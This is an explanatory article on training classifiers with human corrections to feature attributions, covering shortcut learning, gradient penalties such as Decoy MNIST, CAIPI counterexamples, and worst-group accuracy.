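# Training models on human corrections to feature attributions

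## Corrections to explanations and the two ways to train on them

Training on corrections to explanations can change what a machine-learning model relies on, as well as what it answers. Software estimates which parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of an email, led the model to its prediction. A person marks the parts that should not have mattered, and developers retrain the model using those marks. The technique addresses the problem that a model can give correct answers by relying on something irrelevant, which often doesn't show up in test scores.

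A well-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction to examine two classifiers that both recognised the collection's horses with excellent accuracy. The maps for one, a neural network, were brightest over horse and rider, while those for the other, an older kind of model, were brightest over the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting the tag out weakened the older model's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a program had gathered the images from the photo-sharing site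 Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright watermark.

Clever Hans, named in the 2019 title, was a real horse who appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was responding to small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Fitting Hans with blinders, like cutting the tag out of the photograph, removed a cue that had until then accompanied the right answer.

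In the horse photographs the tag is a confounder, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a confounder and fails once the confounder no longer goes with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) emphasizes test performance, describing shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In causal inference, "confounder" means a common cause of two variables. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the word for that meaning, but researchers who work on correcting explanations mostly use it for the misleading feature itself. Shortcuts also occur outside old image classifiers. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists hospital identifiers in medical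 imaging and prompt patterns in large language models among the features that models have exploited.

### Why more labels may not help

Most of the horse photographs had no tag, so the labels contained some evidence against the shortcut. When the confounder and the true feature always occur together, the labels contain no such evidence. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built such a case in *Right for the Right Reasons*, using images of five by five pixels. In every image of the first class, the four corner pixels shared one colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. Images in the second class obeyed neither rule.

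A network that checks only the corners gets every label right, and so does a network that checks only the top row. The training loss measures disagreement with the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two rules, even with a million more images made the same way. In practice, the network consistently learned the corner rule across random restarts. Ross and colleagues got it to learn the top-row rule by marking the corners as irrelevant, without changing the labels.

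The right rule depends on the task, and the data may not show which rule that is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of birds in front of land or water. The background is a distraction if the task is to identify the bird, but it is the relevant evidence if the task is to classify the habitat. The missing information has to come from outside the labelled examples, and a person who knows the task is an obvious source.

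### Three kinds of feature attribution

People need an account of a model's reasons before they can correct them. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) contributed to a single prediction. Research on corrections repeatedly uses three methods to compute these scores.

An input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. It measures how much the score for "wolf", for example, would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. In a linear model, the gradient is the pixel's weight. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended the idea to deep networks by treating the network as roughly linear near one image. Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass, the same kind of computation that training uses, gives the scores for all pixels.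 However, they require a differentiable model, and Ross and colleagues note that they can be too small to be informative when an input is far from the model's decision boundary.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* It can explain the predictions of any classifier without access to the model's internals. For a photograph, LIME cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from the patches present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model may use only a few patches (ten, in one of the paper's examples), and its weights are the attribution. LIME is slow, and took around ten minutes to explain one prediction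 by Google's Inception image network. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that the random sampling can also make the resulting picture imprecise.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced a method of the same name for convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. The last convolutional layer holds a set of small grids, each laid out like the picture and responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a heat map as coarse as the layer, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used. For a network that distinguished doctors from nurses, the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training images came from a search engine, and 78% of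 the doctors were men while 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, and test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. This fix required finding suitable new photographs, which is not always possible.

There is some evidence that attributions help people notice when a model relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad wolf-or-husky classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had taken a machine-learning course and snow is easy to recognise in a picture, so attributions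 probably help less in most other cases.

Attributions can also miss a confounder. Ross and colleagues trained a network on a table that combined measurements of iris flowers and tumours. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test data, so the network depended on them. Input gradients revealed this dependence, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so someone correcting its explanation would have had no flower columns to mark.

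### The interaction loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned the inspection of explanations into a training procedure, which they named CAIPI. It extends active learning, in which a program picks out the examples that are most worth a person's time to label. Training starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, and each round has five steps:

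1. The program selects an example from the pool, typically one on which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label.
3. An attribution method such as LIME computes an explanation of that prediction.
4. A person sees the example, the label and the explanation, and corrects whatever needs correcting.
5. The program adds the feedback to the training data and retrains the model.

The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes later methods with the same cycle. They differ mainly in which explanation they use and how they retrain the model. The first step, selecting examples, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because selecting uncertain examples may keep the person from seeing the cases that need correction. A model that relies on snow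 to recognize wolves, for example, is likely to be confident about a wolf in snow. Friedrich and colleagues selected examples at random in their comparison of six methods.

The person's task depends on the outcome. When the prediction is right for the right reasons, Teso and Kersting ask for nothing. When it is wrong, they ask for the correct label, as in ordinary active learning, but not for a corrected explanation, because they assume the explanation must be wrong too. (This seems too quick, since a heat map can highlight the animal even when the label is wrong.) When the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, someone who saw only the prediction would have nothing to correct, so Teso and Kersting ask the person to point out the components that the explanation marks as relevant but that should not matter.

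Other versions of the loop let the annotator correct both the label and the explanation when the model gets an answer wrong. Teso and colleagues describe a model that classifies a husky as a wolf because of the snow behind it. The annotator supplies the right label and may also mark the snow as irrelevant.

### From a correction to a mask

The simplest way to act on a correction is to delete the offending feature. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers remove words that seemed unrelated to religion from a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. The retrained classifiers did better on websites from outside the newsgroups. Deletion works for a word or a column, but not for snow in a photograph, which has no fixed position. A feature that is irrelevant in one example can also matter in another.

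Most later methods therefore record the correction separately for each example, as a mask with a 1 for each irrelevant feature and a 0 for every other feature. If a loan application has columns for job, salary and age, and a person objects that age should not count, the mask is 0, 0, 1. Ross and colleagues use this convention. Others instead mark the regions that a model should use, and *Learning from Exemplary Explanations* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2023) allows for both. Friedrich and colleagues prefer to mark what is irrelevant, because people usually find it easier to name a wrong reason than to specify the right one, and because rewarding a model for using the right region does not guarantee that it stops using the confounder. Both kinds of marking are laborious. Hagos and colleagues cite one project that collected such annotations on 3,000 chest X-rays.

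The loss route uses the mask in the training loss. Developers keep the usual penalty for wrong answers and add a second penalty that grows with the attribution on the marked features. Ross and colleagues, for example, penalise the input gradients for those features. To minimise the total loss, the model must then fit the labels while relying less on the features the person marked.

The data route changes the training set and leaves the loss unchanged. CAIPI makes copies of the corrected example, alters the marked features in each (for instance, by randomising them) and keeps the label. Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples. The confounder varies across the copies while the label stays the same, so a rule based on the confounder no longer fits the data.

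Both routes help choose between models that fit the labels equally well, but they have different practical requirements. The loss route needs a differentiable model and explanation. The data route works with any model that can be retrained, but someone has to decide which alterations are plausible, and the altered copies take up storage and training time. Both had precedents in text classification, where researchers had been training models on rationales, the words that annotators marked as their reasons, since at least 2007.

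### Worst-group accuracy

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of whether a correction has worked, because the confounder usually correlates with the label in the test set too. The original newsgroup classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts, while a version trained after Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many misleading features by hand scored 88.6%. On the outside websites, the cleaned version did better, scoring 69.0% compared with 57.3% for the original.

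One remedy is to split the test set into groups by label and confounder and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Suppose a test set has 45 wolves in snow, 45 huskies on grass, 5 wolves on grass and 5 huskies in snow. A classifier that relies only on snow gets the first 90 right and the other 10 wrong, so its average accuracy is 90% but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Real models fall between these extremes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then trained to minimize the loss on the worst group and stopped early, which gave 86.0% on the worst group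 and 93.2% on average. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists the same family of methods at 91.4% on the worst group and 93.5% on average. This approach is a serious alternative to corrections because it needs one group label per image and no marks on pixels. But it needs some examples in every group. In the five-by-five images of Ross and colleagues, no image obeys one rule without the other, so there is no neglected group to give more weight to.

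Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group and average accuracy, but it also changed the make-up of the smallest group at test time. One competing method, which was slightly ahead on the original data, then lost about 34.7% of its worst-group performance.

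## Penalising the gradients of marked features: the decoy digits experiment

The best-known version of the loss route penalises a model for being sensitive to features that someone has marked as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and tested it on small networks, mostly with datasets they had built to contain a shortcut. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but the loss is still in use. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues trained image classifiers with it unchanged, and other researchers use it as a baseline for newer methods.

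### The three-part loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Ross and colleagues use a loss with three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{loss} &= \text{right answers} + \lambda_1 \times \text{right reasons} + \lambda_2 \times \text{parameter size} \\
\text{right answers} &= -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \\
\text{right reasons} &= \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}} \\
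\text{parameter size} &= \sum_i \theta_i^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- The index $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the features of each example, and $k$ over the classes.
- $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in example $n$, such as the brightness of one pixel.
- $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to that class.
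- $A_{nd}$ is the mask's entry for feature $d$ in example $n$, with 1 for irrelevant.
- $g_{nd}$ is the input gradient for that feature, computed on the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes.
- $\theta_i$ is one of the model's parameters.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the two penalties count.

The "right answers" part is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The "right reasons" part squares the entries of the input gradient that the mask marks with a 1. Unmarked examples add nothing to this part, so annotators can mark any portion of the dataset. The last part, often called weight decay, is a standard way to keep parameters small.

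One could instead reward the model for large gradients on the features that should matter. Ross and colleagues decided against this because those gradients often ought to be small. For example, brightening one pixel of fur in a clear image of a wolf should barely change a good model's prediction. The target gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be for a relevant one.

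The method uses a penalty rather than a hard ban because people's marks can be imprecise. A model trained this way can still use a marked feature if it improves the model's answers enough. If the mask covers every feature, the method is close to double backpropagation, a technique from 1992 that discourages a network's error from changing quickly when any input changes. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, works out the connection and uses this full mask to defend networks against deliberately misleading inputs.

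Input gradients are practical for this method because training has to recompute the explanations constantly, and gradients are fast to compute. On a laptop, explaining one prediction about a handwritten digit took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with the gradient. A single pass through 50,000 images would therefore take about 21 hours with LIME and about two seconds with gradients. The penalty still slows training, which must differentiate a quantity that is already a derivative. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found that training on photographs of skin lesions took 2.3 times as long with the penalty as without it.

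### A two-feature example

A logistic model with two features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score $z$, and turns the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for class 1. With weights (1, 2) and input (1, 1), the score is 3 and the probability is 0.953. If the example belongs to class 1, the cross-entropy is −log 0.953, or 0.049.

Suppose someone marks feature 2 as irrelevant, so the mask is (0, 1). The sum of the two log-probabilities is log $p$ + log(1 − $p$), and its derivative with respect to the score is 1 − 2$p$. The score rises by 2 for each unit of feature 2, so the gradient of the sum with respect to that feature is (1 − 2$p$) × 2, or about −1.81. Its square, about 3.28, is the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_1$.

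A model with weights (3, 0) gives this example the same score, probability and cross-entropy, but its penalty is zero because it doesn't use feature 2. Only the penalty distinguishes the two models on this example.

If the penalty's weight, $\lambda_1$, were 1, the penalty would be 67 times as large as the cross-entropy, and training would do little except reduce the penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the two terms are roughly equal, which here means about 0.049/3.28, or 0.015. In practice, the comparison uses totals over many examples at the start of training, and an error of a factor of ten in $\lambda_1$ made little difference to their models' accuracy.

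The resulting penalty weights vary widely. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, while Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, got 0.001 from the same rule with other networks and images. Units alone can cause such differences. Storing brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every gradient by 255 and every squared gradient by about 65,000. A penalty weight copied from another paper is therefore of little use.

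The example also shows why the loss uses log-probabilities. The gradient of the plain probability on feature 2 is $p$(1 − $p$) × 2, or 0.09, and its square is about 400 times smaller than 3.28, so a confident model could rely heavily on the marked feature and incur almost no penalty. Ross and colleagues found that the log version performed best.

The log version has its own blind spot at $p$ = 0.5, where 1 − 2$p$ is zero and so the penalty is zero whatever the weight on the marked feature. With weights (2, −2) and the same input, the score and the penalty are both 0, yet raising feature 2 from 1 to 2 would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.12. With more classes, the penalty is also zero when the model gives all of them equal probability.

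At moderate settings this probably does little harm, because the cross-entropy at $p$ = 0.5 is 0.69, which pushes the model towards confident predictions. When $\lambda_1$ is very large, though, the cross-entropy added by staying near $p$ = 0.5 is small compared with the penalty avoided. This may partly explain why excessive weights ruin a model. The networks of Ross and colleagues ended up no better than random guessing, and Koebler and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the weight until about 100,000 and then dropped sharply. Both papers attribute the failure to the cross-entropy becoming negligible.

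### Three datasets with a planted shortcut

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on networks with two small hidden layers. Their simplest dataset, Toy Color, consists of the five-by-five images described earlier. Moving the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule took about 1,000 images with marked corners, or 5% of the dataset.

Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them. Each batch held 256 images, so with only 50 marked images in some 20,000, a random batch would contain fewer than one on average, and the penalty would often be absent. Koebler and colleagues take the same precaution and put 8 marked images in every batch of 72.

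The network switched between the two rules gradually. It used a mixture of them over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of marked images, so a correction can easily be only partly effective.

Marks could also reduce the need for labelled data. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients of every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Penalising the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three different colours can appear in 24 arrangements, while matching corners can appear in only four. A model that can't use a shortcut may therefore need more examples to learn the real task than it needed to learn the shortcut.

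Iris-Cancer, the table of flower and tumour measurements mentioned earlier, has 100 rows and 34 columns, four of them about flowers. The network's accuracy had dropped from 92% to 81% without those four columns. When they were marked, its accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them, averaged over 350 random splits of the data.

Decoy MNIST is the experiment that later researchers took up most often. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the network scored 96% on its test images. Ross and colleagues added a four-by-four-pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images the shade was 255 − 25$y$ for digit $y$, so every zero had a white square and every nine had a dark grey one. In the test images the shade was random.

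Without marks, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. In one case it mistook a seven for a three because of the square. But 55% is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the network must have learned something about the digits too. With the squares marked in the training images, test accuracy rose to the level of the same network on ordinary MNIST.

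This was good evidence that a penalty on explanations can change what a network relies on, not just how its heat maps look. But the test was very favourable to the method, because the program that painted the squares could supply a perfect mask for every image, and the squares never overlapped the part of the image that mattered.

The penalty looks less effective in more recent versions of the experiment. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, report 63.9% average accuracy without correction and 22.4% on the worst digit. The gradient penalty raised these to 92.2% and 85.4%, and a variant that also keeps the gradient small at nearby inputs reached 97.0% and 94.7%. Heo and colleagues made the task harder by placing a decoy as large as the digit beside it and randomly swapping their positions. The penalty then reached only 72.5% average accuracy,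 compared with 15.1% for ordinary training. They argue that a small gradient at the training examples does not guarantee that the decoy has no effect at other inputs, unless strong weight decay keeps the whole model smooth.

Koebler and colleagues replaced the perfect masks with masks made using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. Their software groups the pixels that most supported a prediction into a few clusters. GPT-4o then receives a short description of what each digit looks like and classifies each cluster as relevant or irrelevant. On Decoy MNIST, training on 256 images with these masks gave accuracy close to that achieved with the perfect masks.

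They chose the images on which the classifier was most confident, reversing the usual practice in active learning. They tested this choice on knee X-rays, some of which carried a hospital tag that the classifier had learned to use as a shortcut. The tag appeared in 56% of the images the classifier was most confident about, compared with 25% of a random sample and 2% of the images it was least certain about. Someone who corrected only the uncertain images would hardly ever have seen the problem.

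The decoy digits are much easier than the X-rays. On the X-rays, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 3.0% to 19.1% and left the average almost unchanged at about 59%. The worst-group figure is still far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. Mistaken masks explain only part of this failure. GPT-4o recognised 87% of the clusters containing a tag, and when the newer GPT-5 recognised all of them, the gain grew only from 16 points to 20.

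### Why a validation set cannot set the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by training several models and keeping the one that does best on a validation set, a part of the labelled data held back from training. This fails when the validation set contains the same confounder as the training data. In Decoy MNIST, the held-back training images have the same decoy squares, and a network that uses the squares classifies them more accurately than one that uses only the digits, so choosing by validation accuracy would favour a penalty of zero. The rule of matching the two loss terms avoids this problem because it doesn't require unconfounded data.

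Published comparisons do not always work under this limitation. Heo and colleagues chose settings for their version of the decoy digits using validation images whose decoys corresponded to a random other digit. This is reasonable for comparing methods under equal conditions, but makes the results somewhat optimistic for anyone who lacks such images. A developer who could produce them might do better to add them to the training set.

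### When nobody has marked anything

Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure, find-another-explanation, for cases where nobody knows which features are irrelevant. It produces several models that use different features, and an expert chooses between them.

The procedure first trains a model with an empty mask. It then marks the features with the largest gradients in each example, typically those at least 67% as large as the biggest, which amounts to 2–5% of the entries. A new model trained with this mask has to fit the labels using other features. The procedure adds the features this model relies on to the mask and repeats until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

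On Toy Color, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third had nothing left to use and did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy obtained with clean digits, although some of the last models went back to using the grey squares. On Iris-Cancer, later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. Selecting a model by training accuracy alone would have meant keeping the first, which was the worst, so the procedure still needs someone who knows the task. That person inspects a handful of models instead of marking many examples, which is often worthwhile.

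It can also fail on very simple data. Ross describes points in a plane, with one class at the upper right and the other at the lower left. Either coordinate is enough to separate them, but the first network learned a diagonal boundary that used both. Both features had large gradients everywhere, so the mask immediately covered both and left no unmasked feature for a different second model to use.

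His solution is to train the models at the same time and add a penalty for each pair whose input gradients point in similar directions. For gradients $v$ and $w$, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them, $(v \cdot w)^2 / ((v \cdot v)(w \cdot w))$, plus a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The penalty is 0 for gradients at right angles and 1 for parallel ones. When two networks were trained this way, one learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical one.

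### Marking the relevant region instead

At a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, Tao and Shokri rejected penalising wrong reasons. They argued that a model can avoid the marked features and still not learn the right ones, and that pointing out the right reason is easier than listing every possible mistake. Friedrich and colleagues believe that people find it easier to point out wrong reasons than right ones. Tao and Shokri's mask uses the opposite convention, with 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for all others.

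They also object to adding the two losses together, because the parameter change that improves the answers may conflict with the one that improves the explanations, and training then makes little progress. Their method therefore alternates between two stages and inserts an extra "mapping layer" between the part of the network that extracts visual features and the part that classifies them.

In the first stage, the whole network learns from the labels as usual. In the second, the program blanks out everything except the marked region and records the features the network extracts from what remains. It then adjusts only the mapping layer to make the features of the full image more like those of the marked region, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. The method never computes an attribution, so it does not depend on whether attributions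 can be trusted.

Tao and Shokri tested it on three kinds of small training sets: drawings of foxes and cats that differ in head shape, triangles pointing up or down, and photographs of two similar bird species that differ mainly in beak size. They trained 30 models for each setting and repeated the tests with coloured or plain squares added to the training images as a shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test images without squares.

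| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| The same, with planted squares | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| 100 triangles | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| The same, with planted squares | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| 60 birds | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| The same, with planted squares | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The gradient penalty was much less successful on the birds and drawings than on the decoy digits. It helped with the birds, but with the drawings it either did not help or did slight harm. Two-stage training did better throughout, and its models were more consistent. Pairs of models trained on 50 foxes and cats agreed on 92.7% of test images with two-stage training, 60.0% with the gradient penalty and 56.0% with labels alone. Two models guessing at random would agree on half.

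The gap may partly reflect how the methods were compared. For the drawings, Tao and Shokri tried three learning rates for each stage of their own method and kept the best combination, while the gradient penalty used the learning rate of the labels-only model. They also describe earlier methods as penalising the difference between the attributions and the marked region. Taken literally, this pushes gradients on relevant pixels towards a fixed value, which Ross and colleagues had avoided. If the baseline worked that way, it was weaker than the 2017 method. Two-stage training was also vulnerable to the shortcut, losing 17 points when squares were planted among the foxes and cats.

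Tao and Shokri argue that the marks are worth paying for. They price a label at 1.2 cents and a marked region at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. Marking therefore saves money only if it cuts the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. Fifty marked images of foxes and cats, costing $2.40, gave 75.0% accuracy, about the same as the 75.4% from 500 images with only labels, which cost $6. But matching the accuracy of 1,000 images with only labels took about 300 marked ones, which cost $14.40 instead of $12.

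## Adding altered copies of examples: CAIPI and generated images

Some methods put a correction into the training examples instead of the loss. CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's interactive procedure, does this by adding counterexamples, which are copies of an example with the marked features altered and the label unchanged. The hard part is choosing what to replace those features with.

### From one correction to a set of copies

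For each component that the person marks as irrelevant, such as a word or an image patch, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example, where developers choose $c$ to suit the task. In each copy, it replaces the component's value with a random value, a fixed alternative, or the component's value in another training example of the same class.

One correction therefore adds $c$ copies for every marked component. If someone marks three patches of a photograph and $c$ is 5, the program adds the original photograph and 15 copies. A hundred such corrections add 1,500 copies.

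Teso and Kersting define the procedure so that each copy changes only one component, which is a weakness when a confounder covers several. If a copyright tag spans two patches, every copy still shows half of it, and the model can keep using that half. Their own examples avoid the problem by changing all the marked components at once. For a sudoku puzzle, they suggest filling all the marked cells with random numbers consistent with the label.

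### Why copies reduce the weight on a feature

Teso and Kersting explain the effect of the copies with a max-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine. This kind of model adds up weighted features and separates two classes with the widest gap it can. With two features and labels $y$ of 1 or −1, every training example has to satisfy

$$y\,(w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b) \ge 1$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the feature values, $w_1$ and $w_2$ their weights, and $b$ a constant. Examples for which the two sides are equal lie on the margin, and only these determine the boundary.

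Suppose feature 2 is irrelevant and two copies of a positive example both lie on the margin. Feature 1 equals 2 in both copies, while feature 2 equals 1 in one and −3 in the other. Then $2w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $2w_1 - 3w_2 + b$ both equal 1. Subtracting one from the other gives $4w_2 = 0$, so feature 2 has zero weight. With more features, the same subtraction shows that the weight vector is orthogonal to the direction in which the copies differ, so moving an example along that direction doesn't change its score.

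The argument is only approximate, because copies often lie beyond the margin, where the equality doesn't hold, but they still limit the weight. If two copies of a positive example set feature 2 to $r$ and $-r$, both satisfy the inequality only when the size of $w_2$ is at most $(w_1\phi_1 + b - 1)/r$. Doubling the range of the replacement values halves this limit, so in a linear model two extreme values can restrict the weight more than many similar ones.

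Altered copies can also correct a model that the gradient penalty misses. The earlier model with weights (2, −2) incurred no penalty at the input (1, 1). If a copy raises feature 2 to 2 and keeps the label of class 1, the model's cross-entropy on that copy is 2.1, and training to reduce this loss moves the weight on feature 2 toward zero.

### Tests with simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting simulated the users in their experiments, except in a questionnaire about trust. The simulated corrections contained no errors and covered every irrelevant component that the explanation had highlighted. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when annotators are unreliable, but they did not test this.

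Their first experiment used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added decoy squares, as Ross and colleagues had done with digits. A small network reached 48% accuracy without corrections. Adding one copy of each training image, with the square's shade randomised, raised this to 82%. With more copies per image (they tried three and five), accuracy slightly exceeded the 85% that the gradient penalty achieved.

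This result is good, but the conditions were very favourable. Teso and Kersting corrected every training image at the outset, without any interaction, so one copy per image doubled the training set and five made it six times as large. The copies also closely resembled the test images, since both had random shades. Developers rarely know so precisely how a confounder will vary once the model is in use.

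The second experiment reused the five-by-five images in which the corner rule and the top-row rule always agree. The classifiers were support vector machines whose features indicated whether two given pixels had the same colour. Teso and Kersting chose one rule as the right one and corrected the explanations to match it. In the copies, they recoloured the wrongly highlighted pixels in every way consistent with the label.

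The corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which keeps the sum of its squared weights small (an L2 penalty). It tends to spread small weights over many features, so it could keep using both rules. An L1 penalty, which applies to the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The support vector machine with an L1 penalty favoured the top-row rule by default because it involves fewer pairs of pixels. This machine moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections supported that rule, and it learned the top-row rule faster when they supported the top-row rule.

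Ross and colleagues' network had relied more on the corner rule on the same kind of images. The shortcut a model learns evidently depends on the model and its features as well as the data, so a correction that one model needs may be unnecessary for another.

In the third experiment, a logistic model classified newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. Teso and Kersting used an automatic feature-selection method to label about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated user objected to any others that LIME highlighted. With these corrections, the model's explanations matched the relevant words better throughout training. This is weaker evidence than the clothing test because they chose the relevant words statistically and emphasise the improvement in explanations, not in accuracy on posts without the confounder.

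### Choosing replacement values

A good replacement value removes the confounder, keeps the label correct and adds no new cue. Each of CAIPI's three options can fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

Taking the value from another example of the same class is the riskiest option. If nearly every wolf in the training set stands in snow, the background taken from another wolf photograph will usually be snow too. This would fail completely on the decoy images, because all the training images of one class have the same shade. Taking values from other classes works better because it breaks the link between the confounder and the label.

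A fixed alternative can itself become a confounder. If the program paints the snow grey in every corrected wolf photograph and leaves the husky photographs unchanged, grey backgrounds occur only with wolves, and a model can learn to predict "wolf" from grey. Making the same change to examples of every class prevents this, but CAIPI copies only examples whose explanations someone has corrected, and those may all belong to one class.

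Random values avoid both problems but can look unlike anything in real data. A flexible model might then learn to ignore the background when it is coloured noise but still rely on it when it is snow. This is probably an issue for natural photographs, though it wasn't for the decoys, where all shades are equally realistic. Drawing fresh random values on every pass through the data, a form of perturbation training, adds variety but doesn't make the values more realistic.

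### Human corrections on scans and clothing

Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *CAIPI in Practice*, replaced the simulated user with people. Their interface shows an image, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation, and lets the user draw around the region that should matter, whereas users usually mark the regions that should not. To make the altered copies, the program cuts out the relevant region, then rescales, rotates and shifts it, leaving out the rest of the image.

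They tested the method on CT scans of the chest and abdomen, and on pictures of pullovers and T-shirts. Training started with 100 labelled images and added one more in each of 100 rounds. In half of the runs, users also corrected the explanation when the prediction was wrong. Normally in CAIPI, users give only the label in that case. The table gives each run's highest test accuracy.

| Images | When the program adds copies | No copies | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies |
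|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | Right answer, wrong reason | 96.0% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| CT scans | Also after wrong answers | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Clothing | Right answer, wrong reason | 95.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Clothing | Also after wrong answers | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

Adding more copies brought no clear gain. Without copies, the two procedures are the same, yet their results differ by 0.8 points for the scans and 1.3 for the clothing. Most of the other differences are about as small and could easily be chance, because there was only one run of each experiment. The explanations didn't improve either. Their overlap with the regions people had marked stayed between 40% and 45% for the scans and between 63% and 66% for the clothing.

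The same network reached 94.7% when trained on 14,000 scans and 95.3% when trained on 9,800 clothing images. CAIPI matched these results with only 200 different images, which Slany and colleagues count in its favour. But the runs without copies did equally well, so the explanation corrections cannot be the cause. The selection of uncertain images may not be the cause either, because they made no comparison with 200 images picked at random.

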